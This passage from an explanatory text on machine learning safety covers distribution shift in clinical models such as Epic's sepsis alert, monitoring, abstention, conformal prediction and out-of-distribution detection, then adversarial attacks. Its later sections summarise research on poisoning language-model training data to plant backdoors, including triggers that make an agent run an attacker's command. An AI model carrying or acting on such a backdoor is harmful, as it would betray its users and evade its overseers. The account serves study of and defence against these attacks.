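In the clinic it flags 10.8 percent, which gives $r = 1$ percent. Lipton and colleagues extend this method to any number of labels, using a table of how often the model confuses each pair. The model may be inaccurate, but it has to flag ill and healthy patients at different rates, because otherwise its flags carry no information. With 1,000 patients, the estimate's standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the estimated rate itself. If the classifier flagged only 5 percent of a large group, no disease rate could explain it, so something else must have changed.

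### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked its scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent.

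The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It found 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. These patients made up 7 percent of all sepsis cases and were arguably the only ones an alert could have helped.

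Much of the gap came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a doctor had intervened. Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study's hypothetical scenario left out the validation and tuning hospitals need to do before switching the model on.

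A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients supports the researchers' account. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time when the test included predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62 percent when the test used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent, close to chance, when it used only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's predictions seem to have reflected the doctors' own suspicions, which showed in the tests and treatments they ordered.

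Covid-19 brought a clearer case of shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first Covid patient with the three weeks after. The number of hospital patients fell by 35 percent, yet daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the rise was probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

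Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. In the *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores produced after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. But the score at which the model caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

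The figures also depend on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local fine-tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, as a nurse sees them, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common remedy for alert fatigue, the AUC dropped to 0.53 because muting after early false alarms blocked later true ones.

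### Reweighting the archive

If the hospital knows how its patients differ from the archive, it can make the archive resemble them. Under covariate shift, the developers multiply each example's loss by a weight:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,L(y_i, f(x_i)), \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

With enough data, this average approaches the risk among the new patients. Under label shift, the weight is $q(y)/p(y)$, which the developers can estimate from the alarms as described above.

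Suppose children make up 10 of the 1,000 scans in the archive but half of the new patients. Reweighting gives each child's scan a weight of 50 and each adult's about 0.5. The ten children then account for half of the total loss, and one wrong label among them counts for as much as 99 wrong labels among adults. By a standard measure, the effective sample size $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, the 1,000 weighted scans carry about as much information as 40 unweighted ones. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) describes the same instability in general, with most weights shrinking towards zero while a few become huge. The usual error bounds require the average squared weight to be finite, but according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), this condition often fails in practice. Reweighting cannot help if the archive has no scans of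 children.

Importance weighting can also lose its effect in large networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1. The weights changed the models' predictions early in training, but after enough further training most of the weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. This is likely because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left for the weights to multiply, the same problem that undermined worst-group training on CelebA. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, but how much the weights matter then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the patients.

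Reweighting the training examples cannot fix concept shift. If doctors have changed the definition of pneumonia, the old labels are wrong under the new definition, whatever weight each one is given.

### Watching for drift

Many companies run drift detectors, programs that compare each day's inputs with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, a measure popular in the credit industry, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day brought 50 records, and on fewer than two days when it brought 200. A more elaborate detector almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly every change that Singh then introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classical way to compare two samples, did best. It raised less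 than one false alarm a month and detected a strong change on up to 90 percent of the days after it occurred. The study used only one dataset and altered only one input. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold sharply reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

Even a perfect drift detector would show only that the scans had changed, not whether the model's diagnoses had become less accurate. New scanner software may alter every image slightly without making the diagnoses worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing monitors for raising alarms at such harmless shifts. Concept shift causes the opposite failure, because the correct diagnoses can change while the scans look the same, and a monitor that checks only the scans will raise no alarm.

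Some newer monitors therefore test for a rise in the loss itself. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) frames this as a choice between two hypotheses: the model's risk is still close to its normal level, or it has risen by more than an agreed margin. The monitor limits the probability of a false alarm and, within that limit, is designed to detect real harm quickly. For the hospital, the simplest version is to have a radiologist read a random sample of scans every week, including scans the classifier cleared. This takes staff time, but it can reveal all three kinds of shift.

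### When to answer and when to refer

Monitoring concerns the whole stream of patients. Abstention, the machine learning version of failing safely, deals with one patient at a time. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 unit, a referral to a radiologist costs 0.1, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's best guess is right with probability $c$, answering has an expected cost of $1-c$. The model should answer when

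$$1 - c \le 0.1, \qquad \text{that is, when } c \ge 0.9$$

At 95 percent confidence, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, which is lower than the loss from referral. At 80 percent confidence, the expected loss rises to 0.2, so the model should refer.

When one error is worse than the other, the model refers the cases that fall between those it clears and those it flags. Take the earlier penalties of 50 for a missed pneumonia and 1 for a false alarm, and let a referral have a penalty of 0.5. Clearing a patient with probability $p$ of pneumonia has an expected penalty of $50p$, which is less than 0.5 only if $p$ is below 1 percent. Flagging the patient has an expected penalty of $1-p$, which is less than 0.5 only if $p$ is above 50 percent. The model therefore refers patients to the radiologist when their probability of pneumonia is between 1 and 50 percent.

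These rules work only if the model's confidence is honest. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives confidence $c$, a share $c$ turns out right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

If the model is right on only 80 percent of the scans it marks as 90 percent certain, answering them gives an average loss of 0.2 per scan, twice the loss from a referral. Developers can often correct this with held-out data. A common method uses that data to choose a constant, then divides the model's internal score by it before converting the score to a probability. A score of 2.2 corresponds to 90 percent, and dividing it by 1.6 gives about 80 percent. In a two-label problem, this keeps the scans in the same order of confidence, so it affects how many the model refers but not which ones it refers first.

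A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful, and its calibration may not carry over to another population. A model that gives every patient the average disease rate is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't distinguish between patients. The earlier classifier could have been perfectly calibrated on its balanced training set, even though its predictions of 90 percent corresponded to an actual probability of 16 percent among the hospital's patients.

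Abstaining also has drawbacks. Epic's second sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour for patients who have no blood count yet, so Epic recommends ignoring those scores. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 10 to 30 percent of sepsis patients, depending on the site, met the criteria for sepsis within that first hour and so had no usable score beforehand.

### Confidence far from the data

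A classifier's confidence usually grows with distance from its decision boundary, the line where two labels are equally likely. Suppose a simple model uses only the width $x$ of a white patch on the scan, in centimetres:

$$P(\text{pneumonia} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(x-3)}}$$

The boundary is at 3 cm, and the patches in the archive are between 1 and 5 cm wide. For a 4 cm patch, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 88 percent. If someone leaves a lead apron over part of the patient's chest, producing a patch 10 cm wide, the probability rises to 99.9999 percent, higher than for any scan the model trained on. The archive has no patches wider than 5 cm, so the model is extrapolating beyond its data.

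The threshold rule would send the 3.5 cm patch to a radiologist but give an answer for the lead apron. Distance from the boundary measures how clearly an input falls on one side of a distinction the model has learned, but not whether that distinction applies to the input.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces trust in the model's confidence with a count of its past mistakes. The model outputs a set of labels, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the hospital has 999 labelled scans that it kept out of training, called calibration cases, and accepts an error rate of 10 percent:

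1. For each calibration scan, compute the score $s = 1 - P(\text{correct label})$, using the probability the model gave. A high score means the model found the truth surprising.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, because $(999+1) \times 0.9 = 900$. Call it $t$.
3. For a new scan, output every label whose own score, $1 - P(\text{label})$, is at most $t$.

If $t$ is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 30 percent. A scan with probabilities of 95 percent for pneumonia and 5 percent for healthy gets only the pneumonia label. A scan with 60 percent for pneumonia and 40 percent for healthy gets both labels, so the tool refers it.

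The argument for the guarantee is short. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the score of the patient's true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 900 is therefore 90 percent, and in those cases the set contains the true label:

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 0.9$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of labels for scan $x$. The argument does not require a good or calibrated model, but a bad model produces larger sets.

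The 90 percent is an average over patients and over possible calibration samples. A particular sample of 999 will usually give between 88 and 92 percent. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them children, the sets could be wrong for every child and for 50 adults and still meet the target. Sets with both labels, where the tool abstains, are never wrong. If 600 of the 1,000 patients get both labels, the 100 permitted errors can all fall on the 400 patients for whom the tool gives an answer, an error rate of 25 percent. A hospital that wants 90 percent accuracy among the answered cases has to calibrate for that separately.

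Shift breaks the guarantee at the ranking step. Suppose a new scanner produces blurrier images, and 25 percent of patients now have scores above 0.7. The sets then contain the correct label only 75 percent of the time, while the software still displays "90 percent". Calibrating each label separately protects against pure label shift, because the scores of patients with pneumonia don't depend on how many such patients there are. For covariate shift, statisticians can reweight the calibration cases, but the weights are again unstable, and reweighting doesn't help with kinds of patient missing from the calibration set.

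### Detecting inputs from outside the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch the lead apron directly, by giving each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. Most methods for supervised models reuse the classifier. One family looks at its confidence, in the simplest case the highest probability it gives to any label. Another looks at the network's internal features $e(x)$, the numbers it computes just before choosing a label, and measures their distance from the nearest class. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

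$$d(x) = \min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they normally vary.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both families measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means that the model doesn't strongly favor one known label, which also happens with ordinary inputs. In ImageNet, pictures that show several objects get low confidence although they come from the training distribution, and the detectors barely distinguished them from unfamiliar ones (AUC of about 0.6). Many unfamiliar inputs also get high confidence. Across 14 image models, detectors set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

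Feature distance fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish an unfamiliar input from familiar ones. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because the network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The National Academies similarly call deep learning systems "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires.

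The popular remedies have similar limits. Li and colleagues took a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines and added an "other" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outliers improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10 percent. Measures of epistemic uncertainty got worse at detection as the training set grew, because more data on known classes reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters but provides no information about unknown classes. Even with the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, no detector using the model's features could get the error down to 5 percent on a hard benchmark.

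### What no detector can know

Part of the difficulty would remain with a perfect model of the training data. Let $\pi$ be the share of foreign inputs and $q(x)$ their distribution. By Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{foreign} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

The archive contains information about $p$, the distribution of familiar inputs, but none about $q$, the distribution of foreign ones. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, where familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign inputs a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector built with perfect knowledge of $p$ and allowed to reject 5 percent of familiar inputs would reject everything more than 1.96 from 0, and would catch 52 percent of the foreign inputs. A detector that rejects only values above 1.645 has the same false alarm rate and catches 64 percent. But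 if the foreign inputs are centered on −2 instead, the second detector catches only about one in 10,000. Which detector is better therefore depends on where the foreign inputs lie, which the archive doesn't show.

Any detector that accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs will also let through any foreign inputs that fall inside the region it accepts. These may look exactly like familiar inputs and differ only in their correct answer.

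Recent tests show how much the choice of detector depends on the field. *SABRE* (2026) compared the AUC of several detectors on photographs and on microscope images of tissue:

| Detector | Plant and animal photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 87.9% | 29.9% |
| Energy (combines the scores of all labels) | 98.5% | 43.6% |
| MCM (matches pictures to class names) | 97.7% | 31.2% |

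A detector that scores below 50 percent rates familiar tissue as stranger than real outliers, so a hospital would do better by reversing its output. Density-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, remained effective on tissue. A detector's flag also gives little information about what is wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that common scores separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well but overlapped heavily between different kinds of unfamiliar image, so a doctor can't tell from the flag whether the cause is a new disease or a scanner fault.

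Li and colleagues call detecting foreign inputs with ordinary classifiers fundamentally flawed, which is too strong as practical advice. A detector that catches most lead aprons is worth having if its false alarms are easy to handle and nobody assumes that unflagged inputs are safe. Dietterich considers anomaly detection in images mature and credits large pretrained models with major improvements, but he agrees that no method can guarantee that it will detect every novel input. The critics are more persuasive about what the goal should be. A hospital with a new scanner usually wants correct diagnoses from it, and a detector that rejects every image avoids possible errors only by delaying every diagnosis.

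Some checks don't need a learned detector. The scan's file normally records the patient's age and the make of the machine, so a few lines of code can reject scans of children or scans from unknown machines. These rules can't catch a new disease, but they work for the exclusions the developers knew about.

### When the system is already acting

An RL policy's actions affect which situations it encounters next, so one mistake can lead it into situations its training didn't cover, where more mistakes are likely. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, and each error takes it somewhere unfamiliar. The chance that it is still somewhere familiar after 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. A classifier with the same error rate would mislabel about one input in 100. The conformal guarantee also fails here because the calibration cases came from situations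 that an earlier policy or a person encountered.

Referral works only when the decision can wait. A scan can stay in a queue, but a car on a motorway can't pause at a difficult bend to wait for help, and stopping in the lane may be the most dangerous option. Even for the hospital's scan-ordering policy, ordering nothing is a choice, because the patient keeps getting sicker. Engineers therefore give such a system a fallback controller, a simpler, separately tested program that takes over and brings the system to the least risky state available. That might be a stop on the hard shoulder for the car, or the standard scanning protocol for the hospital.

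The system has to switch to its fallback while the fallback can still succeed. A lorry travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs $25^2/(2 \times 5) = 62.5$ metres to stop. If the system takes half a second to react, the lorry needs another 12.5 metres. A warning 60 metres before an obstacle is too late, however accurate it is. The fallback also has to work in the situation that the policy could not handle. For example, a fallback that steers by lane markings won't work on a road where snow has covered them.

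A system that meets an unfamiliar input has options between carrying on as normal and giving up. The National Academies describe a car whose cameras can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object and gives it more time to react if it can't. In the same report, they warn that a detector that relies on machine learning to tell when a system has left its intended operating conditions, such as when a car designed for clear weather enters fog, makes mistakes of its own.

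Near misses can reveal unfamiliar hazards before they hurt anyone. Dietterich recommends counting them, and points out that a simple distance log will miss some. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car passes 2 metres from her, the log records that the car kept the required distance. To count this as a near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if she had not moved.

### How long a person needs

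When a person is the fallback, the time available has to exceed the sum of several delays:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Better detection shortens only the first delay. A driver who needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer will travel 200 metres at motorway speed in that time. In the Uber and Tesla crashes, the software gave no useful warning and the drivers weren't watching, so the first two delays were both too long. If $t_{\text{harm}}$ is a few seconds, the fallback should be automatic, and a person can take over once the vehicle has reached a safe state.

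Hospitals usually have more time to act. Wong and colleagues found that when Epic's second model correctly flagged a patient, the alert came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the site. Staff attention is scarcer. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff had to assess 21 to 35 alerts, which would take roughly two to three hours at five minutes each.

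Referrals also tend to arrive in bursts, because whatever makes one scan doubtful tends to affect many. Suppose radiologists can read 100 referred scans a day and the classifier normally refers 50. If a new scanner raises referrals to 400 a day, the queue grows by 300 scans every day, and a patient referred at the end of the first week waits about three weeks for a reading. The hospital needs a plan in advance, such as going back to the old scanner or having the radiologists read the most urgent scans first.

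## Deliberate attacks on inputs and training data

An attacker can search for inputs that a model gets wrong, or plant examples in the data it learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the names that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now uses for these attacks. An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack alters the training data and can affect any kind of learning. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse, while targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.

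### Why small changes add up

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of a scan's 50,000 pixels by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of pneumonia. If no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the total can change by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose the pixels range from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A change of 0.01 per pixel is too faint for most people to notice. If every change raises the total, together they raise it by 5, which increases the probability of pneumonia from 10 to 94 percent. Random noise of the same size typically moves the total by only about 0.02, because it mostly cancels out. A classifier can therefore cope well with a noisy scanner and still fail on a much fainter change chosen by an attacker.

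Neural networks are more complicated, but over short distances many behave almost like this sum. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, list this behavior as one of several proposed explanations. Another is that networks use patterns that predict the label but that people don't perceive, much like shortcuts. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes the problem to a severe mismatch between machine and human perception. All three explanations could be true at once.

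Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring.

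### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion by showing it altered examples with their correct labels. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\delta$ is the change to the input, which can be at most $\varepsilon$ in any pixel. The inner step searches for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Worst-group training has a similar form, but here each example has its own worst case. Training takes a lot of computation because it repeats the search for each example as the model changes.

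The formula may also explain why ordinary accuracy falls. In the simple classifier, the worst change lowers the score for the right label by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so training favours a few strong signals over thousands of faint ones. The faint signals carried some real information, which the model now uses less.

### Certifying a radius

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger search won't find a harmful change. Randomised smoothing does offer one, for changes up to a certain size. The hospital makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that the classifier returns most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than

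$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. A small change to the scan moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. After a change of length $r$, the winning label's share is still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is below $R$.

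With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. A change of that length, spread evenly over 50,000 pixels, alters each pixel by only 0.003, less than one step on a scale of 256 greys. The change of 0.01 per pixel in the earlier example has a length of 2.2, far outside the certified radius. Stronger noise would widen the radius if $p$ stayed the same, but it also makes scans harder to read, which lowers $p$. The hospital must estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

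Formal verification is another way to get a proof, by analysing the network's calculations directly. Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising but note that it scales poorly to large networks.

### Robust accuracy since the first defences

Researchers compare defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The usual test lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Early tests used weak attacks, which made many defences look stronger than they were. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and most had robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points lower than originally reported.

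The earliest form of adversarial training searched for the most damaging change to an input in a single step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) retested this method and reports 84.89 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures but 0.00 percent under AutoAttack. Over time, better searches and more training data steadily improved accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a 2019 model at 59.53 percent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from just over 70 to 74 percent.

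*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, and its newest entries date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classifies 75.28 percent of pictures correctly under attack. Without an attack, it gets 93.6 percent right, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy without an attack on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

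Some recent work aims to train robust models with less computation. Fast adversarial training sometimes collapses partway, leaving a model that does well on ordinary pictures but fails under attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a guard against this. About half the runs collapsed without the guard, while four runs with it on a small network all avoided collapse. Those four averaged 50.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the best published fast method. A slower method still did better, but it used several times as much computation.

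Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent however large the models get. They estimate that human accuracy would level off there too, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The benchmark covers only one kind of change, so a model with a high score could still fail on a cropped picture or a road sign with stickers on it.

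### Poisoned training data

A backdoor's trigger works like the "PORTABLE" marker on the pneumonia scans, except that someone has put it there on purpose. The model learns to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen output as it would learn any other shortcut. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that, without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data. Measuring accuracy on clean test data doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because those data lack the trigger.

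Availability poisoning is easier to notice because the whole model gets worse. Halder and colleagues trained language models on text with varying shares $\epsilon$ of random corruption, and found that the loss of quality $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

The constants $C$ and $a$ both increased with model size. In this kind of poisoning, the researchers controlled what share of the data was corrupted. Many people assumed that backdoors also depended on this share, which would make large models safer because they train on much more text.

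### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to try to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

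The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the text for the smallest model at its standard training length, and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the text at both sizes, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

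*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that gibberish is a simple target and that the largest of these models was much smaller than leading ones. A follow-up suggests that harder targets need far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on a user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training and used clean data in later stages, including RL. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text and tried each test prompt 32 times. The most effective type of trigger succeeded at least once on 13 percent of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 93 percent for one with 4 billion.

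All three models trained on the same amount of text, and therefore on the same number of poisoned documents, and the larger models were more vulnerable. For a less effective trigger, though, the success rate on the largest model fell from 20 percent to 1.4 percent when the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, which is still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The near-constant number therefore seems to hold for a given behaviour, but can't serve as a general threshold.

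In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. Their poison had no trigger and made models favour one company over another. After fine-tuning on clean examples, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. The trends may differ because clean examples can correct a general preference but contain nothing to correct a model's response to a trigger they never include.

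### What people can check

A hospital with 10,000 labelled scans can have a second radiologist check every label in about 170 hours, at a minute per scan. If an attacker has changed 10 labels, checking only 500 random scans gives a 40 percent chance of finding any of them. Label audits also miss what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the image but leaves the correct label in place.

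Nobody can read all the text used to train a large language model. The 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' study trained on about 260 million documents, assuming 1,000 tokens (word pieces) per document. A random check of 10,000 documents would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. Getting text or images into such collections is not very hard. Graf and colleagues estimate that attackers could use public comments to poison 0.13 percent of crawled web documents, even after the usual filters. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of a typical collection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of a collection of 400 million images for about $60.

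For smaller datasets, some defences limit the damage without identifying the poisoned data. The hospital could divide its archive into 50 parts by a fixed rule, train a classifier on each, and take the majority vote. A planted scan falls into one part and can change only one vote. If the vote is 35 for "pneumonia" and 15 for "healthy", nine planted scans can at worst make it 26 to 24, so the result is still "pneumonia". The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

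Hu and colleagues recommend controlling where training text comes from, but consider it more practical to check what an agent does. A developer can limit the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require human approval for risky commands. These measures can prevent the harm even if the backdoor remains.

### An opponent KataGo had not met

In RL, an attacker may not need to tamper with the training data or the input. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using only legal moves.

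The adversarial program lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human experts learned to use the same tactic without a computer's help. More thinking time helped KataGo somewhat, but the adversarial program still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

Let $J(\pi, \nu)$ be KataGo's expected reward when it follows policy $\pi$ and its opponent follows $\nu$. A policy that nobody can exploit would solve

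$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi, \nu)$$

Idealised versions of self-play reach that solution, but in practice KataGo trained against opponents much like itself. These opponents rarely set this trap, so KataGo got little training in escaping it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The defended program never lost to the original opponent, but after further training that opponent won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent of the computing power spent on the defence.
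- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81 percent of games with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. Its success fell when the defender searched further ahead.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another. The ring attack still worked, which makes the original network design an unlikely cause and points towards self-play.

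The defences made attacks harder and protected well against known opponents, but KataGo didn't learn a general rule about rings, which a novice can learn quickly. Go should be easy to defend, since its rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones or pass. A driving policy faces people who can behave in many more ways, though few would gain from making it crash.

### Were the early frameworks right to leave attackers out?

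Neither the Uber nor the Tesla crash involved an attacker. Amodei and colleagues also limited their agenda to unintended harm, which was a reasonable division of research work because security researchers were already studying attacks. They had fooled spam filters by 2004 and poisoned a system for detecting computer worms by 2006. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues added a list of intentional failures.

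Accident analysis alone was a poor basis for judging whether a finished system is safe. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses can count for little in that analysis, but an attacker who finds it can cause it every time. Varshney and Alemzadeh could have covered such attacks with their safety reserves, which are based on a model's worst case, but they applied them to unknown conditions and not to an opponent searching for a weakness.

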